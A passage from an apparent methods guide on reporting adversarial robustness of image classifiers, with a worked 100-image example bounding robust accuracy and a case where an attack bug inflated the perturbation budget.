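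Later evidence supports the same conclusion but is weaker. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes showing a lecture audience two images with perturbations of at most 8/255. Like the network, most people saw a road in the image that originally showed a house, and a mountain in the one that originally showed the sea. The images were selected, and the audience chose from a short list of classes.

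Very large budgets also allow the opposite mistake. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies perturbations so large that the input is far from any natural image, yet the model confidently keeps its original answer. A robustness curve would count that as a success for the classifier, so a report should say where its curve stops and why. If people have checked the fooling inputs, the report can give robust accuracy both with and without those that no longer show the original class.

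### A report on 100 inputs

Suppose a test at a budget of 8/255 uses N = 100 images. Each image belongs to one of four groups:

- M images that the classifier gets wrong without any perturbation
- F images for which an attack or verifier found a fooling input within the budget
- P images that a verifier proved safe
- U undecided images

The classifier is robust on all P images and on none of the M + F images. Each undecided image could go either way, so the true robust accuracy lies between

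P/N and (P + U)/N

Since the four counts add up to N, the upper bound also equals 1 − (M + F)/N. The gap between the bounds is U/N.

| Stage | Wrong at the start | Fooled | Proved safe | Undecided | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attack | 8 | 33 | 0 | 59 | 0–59% |
| More attacks | 8 | 38 | 0 | 54 | 0–54% |
| Verifier on the remaining 54 | 8 | 41 | 42 | 9 | 42–51% |

More attacks can only lower the upper bound on robust accuracy. The verifier moves both bounds, because it finds three fooling inputs that the attacks missed and proves 42 images safe. It times out on the other nine, which stay undecided. A paper that used only attacks would normally report 54% as the robust accuracy, although that figure is an upper bound.

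The count of images wrong at the start also helps readers distinguish the attack's success rate from the classifier's error rate under attack. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* counts an untargeted attack as successful only on images that the classifier originally got right. Before the verifier runs, this success rate is 38/92, or 41%, while the classifier is wrong on 46% of all images. Subtracting the success rate from 100% would give 59%, which overstates the robust accuracy.

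Repeating the counts at every budget turns the curve into a band between the two bounds.

These bounds apply only to the 100 images tested. For a random sample of that size and a robust accuracy near 50%, the sampling error is about 10 percentage points either way at 95% confidence. With 1,000 images it is about 3 points.

To let others repeat the test, the report should also state the norm, the pixel scale, the code version, the loss, the number of steps and restarts, and the verifier's time limit. Before counting an attack as successful, the tester should reload the saved image, run the classifier on it and measure its distance from the original.

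Fort describes a case where the last check would have caught a serious error. An attack on a defence that Fort had co-developed ran for up to 20 rounds, and each round could change the image by up to 8/255 from the previous round's result, so the total change could reach 160/255. The attack's developers, who had reported a robust accuracy near zero, acknowledged the mistake. With the total change limited to 8/255, Fort measured a robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100. Fort tested a stronger version of the defence, so the error may not explain the whole difference.
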